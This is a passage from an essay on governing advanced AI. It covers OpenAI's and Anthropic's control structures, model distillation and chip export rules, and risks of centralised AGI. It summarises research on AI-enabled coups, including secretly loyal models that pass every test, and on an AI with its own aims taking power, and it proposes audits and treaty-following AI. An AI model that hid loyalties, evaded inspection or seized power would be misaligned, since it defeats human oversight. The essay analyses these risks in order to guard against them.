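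The directors also made mistakes that had nothing to do with the company's structure. They gave the staff no evidence against Altman, and the interim chief executive they appointed, Mira Murati, soon sided with the employees. The board might have kept more of the staff if it had given a detailed explanation and chosen a successor they respected. It is hard to tell from one case how much poor preparation contributed to the failure.

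*Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* (Gioino, 2026) describes how the law professor Jesse Fried and his co-author Idan Reiter compare OpenAI with the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's. When Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it accepted independent directors who could overrule it to protect the brand's social mission. In 2021 those directors decided to end sales through the brand's Israeli licensee. In 2022 Unilever gave the licensee permanent rights to sell the ice cream in Israel and the territories it controls, the outcome the directors had tried to prevent. In both companies, the directors responsible for the mission could make a decision, but someone else held the assets needed to get around it.

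### OpenAI's restructuring in 2025

In October 2025 OpenAI turned its for-profit business into a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must balance profit against a stated public purpose. OpenAI's nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the equity. Microsoft held about 27%, and employees and other investors held the rest.

The Foundation can appoint every director of the company, a right that does not depend on its 26% stake. Its Safety and Security Committee can also veto decisions on safety. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise the nonprofit, made its continued control a condition of accepting the change. They could go to court if OpenAI broke the terms, so people outside the company can enforce the new arrangement.

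Fried doubts that the Foundation will restrain the company much. Nearly all of its directors also sit on the company's board, which he says Altman selected. He also expects OpenAI to ask the attorneys general for looser terms if the structure makes it hard to sell shares to the public. Gioino reports that Fried nonetheless thinks the guardians are no more legally constrained than in 2023. These views are compatible, because directors who are unlikely to oppose management now might have successors who would.

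The restructuring did little to fix the weakness that decided the 2023 crisis. Microsoft kept a licence to OpenAI's models until 2032 but gave up its right of first refusal to supply OpenAI's computing power. OpenAI now depends less on one partner, but a dismissed chief executive could look for chips from several companies, and the staff would have more places to go.

### Anthropic's trust and its founders

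Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded in 2021, divides control between its founders and a trust. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October, sets out five classes of shares for when the company goes public.

| Class | Holder | Votes | Share in profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders and others | At most 49.9% on general matters | Yes |
| F | A company owned by seven founders | 50.1% on general matters | No |
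| T | Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes most directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters | No |
| N | Mainly partners such as Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires them | Yes |

The trustees cannot have a financial stake in Anthropic, and they elect their own successors. One of the five seats is vacant, and the others are held by the head of a global health organisation, the head of a security think tank, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a physicist. The trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy, as Popular AI (2026) points out in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*. To stop Anthropic from releasing a model, they would have to work through the directors they had chosen.

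Those directors first made up a majority of the board in April 2026, but one of them resigned in May. *Anthropic's corporate structure*, by the pseudonymous writer loops (2026), reports that in early October the trust had filled three of its four seats, and three other directors made up the rest of the board. The chief executive, Dario Amodei, could break a tie unless he had a conflict of interest, as he would in a vote on his own dismissal. The trustees had given up their majority by leaving one seat empty, although they could restore it by filling that seat.

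The founders hold a single Class F share, which lets them fill the board seats that the trust does not and normally decide other shareholder votes too. Selling more stock cannot dilute its voting power. Wise (2026), in *Anthropic IPO Live*, notes that any four of the seven founders can determine how the share is voted. Two of the founders, Dario and Daniela Amodei, are siblings. If the founders cannot reach a majority, the share's votes are split in the same proportions as the Class A votes, which lets the other investors decide.

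Founder control ends once fewer than three of the seven founders have remained in their joint company for 90 days. With exactly three left, two people could therefore cast 50.1% of the votes. The figures in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) imply that each founder owns about 1.4% of Anthropic. All seven have pledged to give away 80% of their stakes. Once they do, four of them could control the vote while owning about 1% of Anthropic between them. They would have less reason to chase profit, but they would also lose less money from a bad decision.

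After the founders' share disappears, directors will serve staggered three-year terms, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*. That would slow down anyone who bought most of the stock to take over the company. The trust would also still elect most of the board, because its right to do so has no expiry date.

### Who can overrule the trust

The trust's power can still change. In *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), published by the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, the trust's own lawyers described a safeguard for investors that would let a large enough majority of stockholders act against the trustees. The majority required would rise over time, because Anthropic would need a firmer commitment as its technology became more powerful. Fried calls this a "kill switch" and regards it as an advantage, because trustees who know that investors can remove them will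 avoid the kind of confrontation that destroyed OpenAI's board.

It is unclear how anyone would use the switch. loops found no such provision in the company's charter from before the share sale. That charter required both the trust's consent and large majorities of several classes of stockholders to convert the trust's share into ordinary stock. Any way to override the trust therefore had to be in the trust agreement. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026) reported four days before the filing that the trust's terms were still undisclosed.

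The new shares also change who could assemble a majority. If the rule counts general votes, outside investors cannot reach half without the founders. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Anthropic's employees would apparently have a vote, which should make a dispute less destructive than the one at OpenAI, where staff had to threaten to resign to defeat their board. Their vote also means that the trustees could probably win a fight with the chief executive only if the founders or the employees were divided.

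| Limit | Who can enforce it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Foundation appoints the board | The Foundation's directors | Nearly all of them sit on that board |
| OpenAI's safety veto | The Foundation's safety committee, backed by two attorneys general | OpenAI can ask to renegotiate |
| Anthropic's trust elects most directors | The trustees, backed by the courts | Founders and employees can overrule them |
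| Investors cannot outvote Anthropic's founders | A majority of the founders | It lapses if too many founders leave |
| Anthropic must balance profit with public benefit | Shareholders who sue | Courts usually defer to directors |

Under Delaware law, anyone who owns at least $2 million of a listed public benefit corporation's stock can sue its directors for failing to balance its aims. Many more people can sue than before the share sale. But directors will normally win if they were informed, had no personal interest in the decision, and made a choice that a sensible person could have made. Customers and people harmed by the technology cannot bring this kind of case unless they also own enough stock.

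Suppose the trust's directors dismissed Dario Amodei for planning to release a model they thought was dangerous. If the founders and most employees agreed with him, they could try to change the trust's powers or leave. Google could hire them, since it already builds frontier models and has enough chips for their work. Anthropic would still have its model weights and contracts, but it would have to find people who could use them.

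Amazon and Google have no general voting rights in Anthropic, but they supply much of its computing power. *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) reports that Anthropic has committed to $417 billion in future leases for computing and other infrastructure. Mowshowitz puts its total computing commitments at about $800 billion, roughly six times its cash. The suppliers would lose an enormous customer if they cut Anthropic off, so each side has some leverage over the other. Anthropic is in a better position than OpenAI was in 2023 because it has more than one large supplier.

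### Letting the world buy shares

The philosopher Nick Bostrom would spread control of AGI much more widely, through the stock market. In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, Bostrom (2025) describes a model in which one or more companies would develop AGI under their host country's laws, and people and governments around the world could buy shares. Investors can already rely on established company law, whereas a state-led consortium would need a new treaty. Bostrom is not very confident in the idea, but he thinks it compares well with the realistic alternatives.

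One of Bostrom's arguments uses the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that runs from 0, when everyone has the same amount, to almost 1, when one person has everything. If the United States nationalised AGI and gave every American an equal stake, 4.2% of the world's people would own all of it, which gives a coefficient of about 0.96. Bostrom estimates that the coefficient for share ownership worldwide is 0.90 to 0.92, so open investment would be slightly more equal. Taxes on profits and dividends would spread the money further.

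This is a reasonable argument about income, but control does not divide the same way. Somebody with a millionth of the shares gets a millionth of the profits but has practically no influence. Bostrom's illustration also gives founder shares 1,000 votes each and ordinary shares one. If a company had 999 ordinary shares and one founder share, the founder would win every vote with a thousandth of the equity. Bostrom says that votes should ideally be widely distributed too, but founders have little reason to agree. Anthropic's Class A buyers will get a share of any profits, but the company warns them in its filing that they generally cannot affect the outcome "regardless of how they vote".

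The host government is an even greater obstacle. Bostrom expects governments to be tempted to expropriate an AGI company, because it might earn vast profits while employing few people and putting many others out of work. To guard against this, he proposes using the legal devices that multinational companies already use, making public pledges or treaties against nationalisation, and placing data centres in several countries. Foreign governments could seize the data centres on their territory if the United States broke its word. They might also hold keys that let several of them together disable the chips remotely.

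Wide ownership is also supposed to discourage a government seizure, because senators, pension funds and wealthy donors who owned shares would lose money and lobby against it. But the US Constitution lets the government take property if it pays fair compensation, and an investor who received a good price might not object. The government could also take over the company's decisions without taking any shares. It could forbid exports, make the company serve the military first or decide who was allowed to see the weights. Property law would give foreign shareholders little protection against such orders, especially if the company still made a profit.

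Bostrom accepts that the government may have to work very closely with the company, because AI could develop faster than officials can write rules. The government might put representatives inside the company or form a partnership with it. Government officials would then learn who ran the systems and where the model weights were stored, which would make a later takeover easier. Bostrom also concedes that China might keep its own AGI projects even if it owned part of an American one, though he hopes a stake would make it less desperate to win.

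In one version of the proposal, a single company would buy its rivals, and the government would waive its competition rules. In the 2023 crisis, OpenAI's employees could overrule their board partly because Microsoft was ready to hire them. Employees of the only AGI company would have nowhere comparable to go, so its board could dismiss a chief executive more safely. But if the chief executive already controlled the board, the staff would have lost their best means of resisting.

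## How AI changes the incentives to stay, seize control or leave

When a member leaves a union, the remaining members normally lose whatever it takes with it. Ukraine took its farmland and factories when it left the Soviet Union, and if OpenAI's engineers had left in 2023, the company would have lost their skills. But a member could leave an AI union with a copy of the weights without depriving the others of them. Countries that never joined could also get some of what the members had paid for by stealing the weights or imitating the model.

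### Theft and imitation

Anyone who steals a model's weights gets the whole model at once. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) relays a Financial Times report that both companies are at or just below level 3 on the research organisation RAND's five-level scale for protecting weights. A company at level 3 can keep out criminal gangs but can't reliably stop skilled hackers who work for a government.

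In distillation, a developer asks a strong model many questions and trains another model on the answers, which doesn't require breaking into anyone's systems. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese documents, includes a small example. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with another OpenAI model, and used the resulting 10,750 bilingual examples to train an Alibaba model further. Distillation can pass on selected skills but not everything the stronger model can do, and the developer still needs chips.

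In September 2026 the US National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI accused six Chinese companies (DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI) of distilling American models on an industrial scale. According to the agencies' *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), the companies had extracted billions of tokens (small pieces of text) since at least late 2024. They bought access through resellers that hid where the requests came from, shared premium subscriptions among teams of developers, and switched routes automatically when a provider blocked them.

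The agencies call distillation the core of these companies' strategy. They list GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek used to train R1 and V3, but GPT-5 came out in August 2025 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September, months after R1. DeepSeek may have used the two newer models for later updates.

A US official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with US models, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Chen and Li reported in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (2026) that China's Commerce Ministry called the US accusations groundless and described distillation as a common, neutral technique.

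The recent crackdown by OpenAI and Anthropic provides some evidence of how much distillation matters. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that Z.AI missed the planned November 2026 release of its next flagship model, GLM-5.5. One person familiar with the matter blamed the delay partly on better safeguards against distillation. The article also reports that Z.AI released a smaller model that month which, the company says, matches models about three or four times its size because of a new design. Distillation therefore seems to matter a good deal, but one late model can't show that it matters most. New American chip restrictions also took effect in November, so if Chinese developers fall further behind over the next year, it will be hard to tell which measure caused it.

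One of the more attractive ways for an AI union to stop members from leaving with the model is to let them use it only through the centre's servers. Distillation weakens this safeguard. A member government whose officials, schools and hospitals sent millions of questions a day could easily hide 5,000 more among them. The American agencies recommend that companies subtly alter the answers they give suspected distillers. If the centre did that, it could secretly give any member a worse model, and the member would have trouble proving it.

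Every member with a leading model would also have to guard it. After OpenAI and Anthropic made distillation harder, Chinese developers turned to Google's models, according to The Information's *Google’s Gemini Becomes Hottest Distillation Target in China After Rivals Crack Down*. *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Moonshot began using Meta's models as well. A company that checks its customers less strictly keeps the revenue, while all its competitors share the harm. This free riding would be difficult to stop without inspectors.

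Copying makes fragmentation more likely, because a member that leaves can keep much of what it had and an outsider has less reason to join. It also makes a monopoly harder to keep. But copying through distillation works only if the leader lets outsiders use its best models. If it kept them for itself, rivals would have to steal the weights or find the methods on their own.

### Why chips make leaving harder

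Anyone who copies an AI model still needs physical chips to run it. Chinese companies that could not import Nvidia's best chips had been renting access to them in other countries. In November 2026 the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued a rule to restrict this, which it said was meant to stop companies from using remote access to get around the existing limits on chip shipments (BIS 2026).

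The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that, under the rule, a seller needs a licence if it knows that the chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China or another country under an American arms embargo. The threshold is equivalent to roughly 760 Nvidia H100 chips, less than 1% of the capacity of Huawei's Horinger site. Data centres that share work over a network count as one, so an operator can't avoid the rule by splitting a customer's chips among them. The rule also applies if the data centre takes on such customers after buying the chips.

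Data centres that already serve Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". The United States can't easily take back chips already in Malaysia, so its main threat is to withhold the next ones. That may still be a serious threat. Moonshot normally releases a major model every six months but expects to need a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing power, people familiar with the company told Reuters.

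A similar rule could punish a country for leaving an AI union. If Brazil left with a copy of the weights but had no large data centre, it might plan to rent chips in Singapore. The United States could extend the rule to companies with Brazilian headquarters, and Brazil would then have trouble renting chips in any country that buys them from America. This would make leaving harder without anyone seizing property or sending troops.

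But the United States, not the union, would decide when to apply that penalty. It could punish a member that left because Washington had broken the rules. The November rule already treats American companies better than others. Sales of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand now need a licence, except for qualifying buyers headquartered in the United States. Washington can also change its policy quickly. It published a worldwide licensing system in January 2025, announced in May that it would not enforce it, and formally removed most of it in November 2026.

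Chips therefore favour centralisation under the dominant member, at least until others can make enough of their own. The same rule abolished the 2025 system's export-control category for model weights. The government now concentrates on chips, which it can count, and largely leaves companies to secure the weights themselves.

### Can a small lead become permanent?

The American slave states' share of the Senate declined over decades, which gave them time to bargain, threaten and finally secede. AI could shift power much faster if it takes over AI research. A developer might be six months ahead of its rival when its systems start doing most of its research, ten times as fast as people did. By the time the rival reached the same stage, the leader would have made progress that would have taken people five years. If research became only 1.5 times as fast, the leader would have made nine months'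 worth of progress, a far less dangerous lead.

Institutions are unlikely to keep up if AI changes these incentives quickly. Intelsat's members took more than eight years to replace their interim agreement, and the United States and Russia argued for five years about one missile.

*Thoughts on AGI and world government* (MacAskill and Hadshar, 2026) describes how the first AGI project might become a world government without planning to. Someone has to decide what values and instructions the AGI will follow, and the obvious choice is the project's board. If the AGI then quickly improves itself into superintelligence, the board will control systems far stronger than anyone else's. These systems might automate almost the whole economy, build an army, disarm other countries without bloodshed and stop rivals from developing the same technology. The project could still choose to share power, but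 nobody could force it to.

They regard this as one possibility among several and hold their conclusions weakly. In their view, a private company is the least likely to reach this position, because its government can watch it and take it over. A single government would be harder to stop, but others could threaten war or withhold chip equipment unless it shared the weights. An alliance of governments would be harder still to stop, since it might include all the main chip suppliers and leave fewer countries outside to object. A union with enough members to restrain the United States could therefore be stronger against everyone outside it.

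Rivals have repeatedly caught up so far. Chinese developers are only months behind, and CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* cites researchers who say China's embrace of open-weight models is closing the gap. But this happened while American companies sold access to very strong models, Chinese companies could rent Nvidia chips abroad, and people did most AI research. All three conditions are changing. So the record is good evidence that leads have been hard to keep, but weaker evidence about whether rivals could catch a leader that automates its research and keeps its best model to itself.

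The disagreement comes down to a few assumptions.

| Question | The leader pulls away if | Rivals catch up if |
|---|---|---|
| How much does AI speed up research? | Several times over, for a year or more | Only a little, or until experiments run short of chips |
| Can others learn its methods? | It keeps its best models and staff to itself | They can distil, steal, hire or rediscover them |
| Does it need other countries? | It already has enough chips and electricity | It still needs their factories and equipment |
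| Can others respond in time? | They notice too late or can't agree | They see the lead growing and act together |

The argument for a world government also assumes that the AI will do what its developers want. If it doesn't, nobody will have control to share or monopolise.

A growing lead in AI favours centralisation, but a union may break apart first if its members expect such a lead. MacAskill and Hadshar warn that excluded countries might steal weights, take shortcuts on safety or attack the project because they fear being ruled by it. Members of a union might do the same if they expected the largest member to take over.

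#### Do more governments make a takeover less likely?

MacAskill and Hadshar use a simple calculation to show why several governments should share the project. If each democracy has a 20% chance of having a leader who wants to make the project autocratic, and four governments would have to cooperate to do so, the chance that all four have such leaders is 0.2⁴, or 0.16%.

This assumes that the four leaders' intentions are independent, but the same economic crisis or political movement can affect many democracies at once. If there is a 5% chance that something turns all four governments authoritarian together, the total risk is more than 5%, over 30 times the estimate that assumes independence. A reader commenting on the essay similarly argues that a world government should be able to withstand several simultaneous failures, especially correlated ones.

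The calculation also depends on how many governments actually have to agree. In MacAskill's own plan for a consortium, the United States would win every ordinary vote alone, so only one government would have to agree to those decisions, and the risk is still 20%.

MacAskill and Hadshar would also give each country a fixed share of the votes that reflects its size. If votes followed population instead, a government could gain power by creating digital citizens, or by using artificial wombs and robots to raise children. Territorial federations have had a milder version of this problem, as when the American slave states gained seats by counting people they did not allow to vote. Fixed shares prevent such manipulation, but they could become very unfair if populations changed greatly. This is one reason MacAskill and Hadshar want the first arrangement to be temporary.

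### When orders no longer need people

Seizing control of a union has always required many people to obey. The Soviet coup of August 1991 failed partly because important army and security units refused to attack Yeltsin. Similarly, OpenAI's directors could not run the company without its engineers. Safeguards such as courts and elections work only because enough officials, soldiers and voters will not go along with someone who ignores court rulings or election results.

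*AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that advanced AI could remove this check, even in an established democracy. The paper focuses on systems that surpass the best human experts in areas such as weapons design, strategy and hacking. The people most likely to misuse them would be heads of state, military officials and leaders of AI projects.

AI could make it easier to seize control in three ways. A president or general could replace soldiers and civil servants with AI systems loyal to that one person, and would then not need to persuade anyone to join a coup. An AI company's leader could secretly train systems to be loyal to their maker. Those systems might behave normally in every test, help build later systems with the same hidden loyalty, and act only once the army depended on them. Finally, a few people with access to much better AI than everyone else could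 use it to plan and carry out a takeover.

In an AI union, the centre or the dominant member would have the best opportunity to seize control. Half of the computing power in MacAskill's proposed consortium would be in the United States. An American president who ordered the seizure of the American sites today would need guards, engineers and officials to cooperate, and some might refuse or warn the other members. If robots guarded the sites and AI systems ran them, a handful of people might be able to take over.

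Human obedience has never been a reliable safeguard, though. Nigerian soldiers overthrew their own government twice in 1966, while Putin took away the Russian governors' power with little resistance from officials. An army of AI systems that refused every illegal order might be safer than either country's army was. But that would depend on whose orders the systems accept, and somebody has to settle that before the systems replace the people who could object.

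Davidson and colleagues recommend that AI companies train their models to follow the law and refuse to help with coups. Outside experts would examine the models, the training data and the code for secret loyalties. Security would have to be strong enough to stop even a company's senior executives from using a version without safeguards. Companies would also tell several independent groups what their models can do and give them access to the models.

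They want governments to make these measures compulsory and to build technical expertise in the legislature as well as the executive. Under their proposals, a government would buy military AI from more than one company, and no single person would command enough of it to stage a coup. They also advise against a single centralised AI project unless it is necessary to reduce other dangers.

A union could apply several of these remedies more easily than a single country could, because its members distrust one another and would each want their own auditors. Six governments checking an AI system for a secret loyalty are more likely to find one than a company that has already promised there is none. But auditing is hard even with full access, and the most important systems would probably be military ones that no government would let foreigners inspect. On balance, the disappearance of human labour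 favours centralisation, and these measures would weaken that tendency but not reverse it.

In the online discussion of *AI-enabled coups*, one commenter argues that a person who uses AI to seize power has to trust it. Once people stop supervising the systems, an AI with aims of its own could easily take power for itself. That risk might deter a cautious leader, but a reckless one would put everybody in danger.

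AI labour also helps members that want to leave. A small country with chips and a copy of the weights used to need hundreds of experienced researchers to improve the model. If the model can do much of that work, the country will need far fewer. It would probably still fall behind a leader with ten times as many chips.

### Could AI enforce the agreement?

Inspectors who check a rival's data centre learn its secrets, which is one reason governments refuse inspections. An AI inspector could read every training log, report only whether a run had broken the limit, and delete what it had read. Even a disloyal AI inspector could leak at most 365 bits a year, about 45 letters of text, if it could send out only one "yes" or "no" a day.

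AI could also search satellite images, electricity records and company accounts for undeclared sites. In the model union with a return of 0.80, if inspectors catch only one cheat in four, the fine has to be 4 units, and members will pay it only if they would lose at least another 3.2 units by leaving. If AI helps inspectors catch nearly every cheat, a further loss of about 0.2 units is enough. Better monitoring would let a union hold together without making its members so dependent on it. But cheats could also use AI to hide, and nobody yet knows which side would gain more.

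Neither the United States nor China would trust an AI inspector that the other had trained, because it might be secretly loyal to that country and overlook its violations. Each country could instead place its own inspector at the other's sites and send people to investigate any breach it reported. Both governments would first have to examine the inspectors' weights, and the host would have to prove, perhaps with the help of secure hardware, that the logs it gave the inspector were complete. The inspectors would only supply evidence, so the members would still have to agree on a punishment.

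*Treaty-Following AI* (Maas and Olasunkanmi, 2025) suggests building treaty compliance into the AI systems that governments use. These systems would follow their users' instructions unless that would break a particular treaty. If a minister ordered one to hide a forbidden training run from inspectors, it would refuse, as an honest official might. This could restore some of the protection lost when AI replaces officials. It would also make a government's promise more credible, because breaking it would take more than a change of mind.

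Like a rule in a model specification, this would fail if the government retrained the system or used a different one, unless its chips ran only approved models or inspectors could check which model it was using. It would be most useful against a sudden decision by a new leader, who would need time to replace the systems, during which other members might notice.

The systems would also need a common interpretation of the treaty. An American system might not count private use of a new model for AI research as "deploying" it under MacAskill's draft, while a Dutch system might. Letting each country train its own system to interpret the treaty would reproduce the disagreements countries already have over treaties.

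If the centre alone decided what the agreement meant, it could change how every member's AI behaved with a single update. Courts have less power, because people can resist a ruling they think is wrong, as the Republicans did after the Dred Scott decision. AI systems built to comply would obey a bad interpretation immediately. A safer design would let each member run its own systems and test any new interpretation on agreed examples. Updates would take effect only after most members approved them. This would slow urgent changes, but it would keep the centre from rewriting the agreement through the software meant to enforce it.
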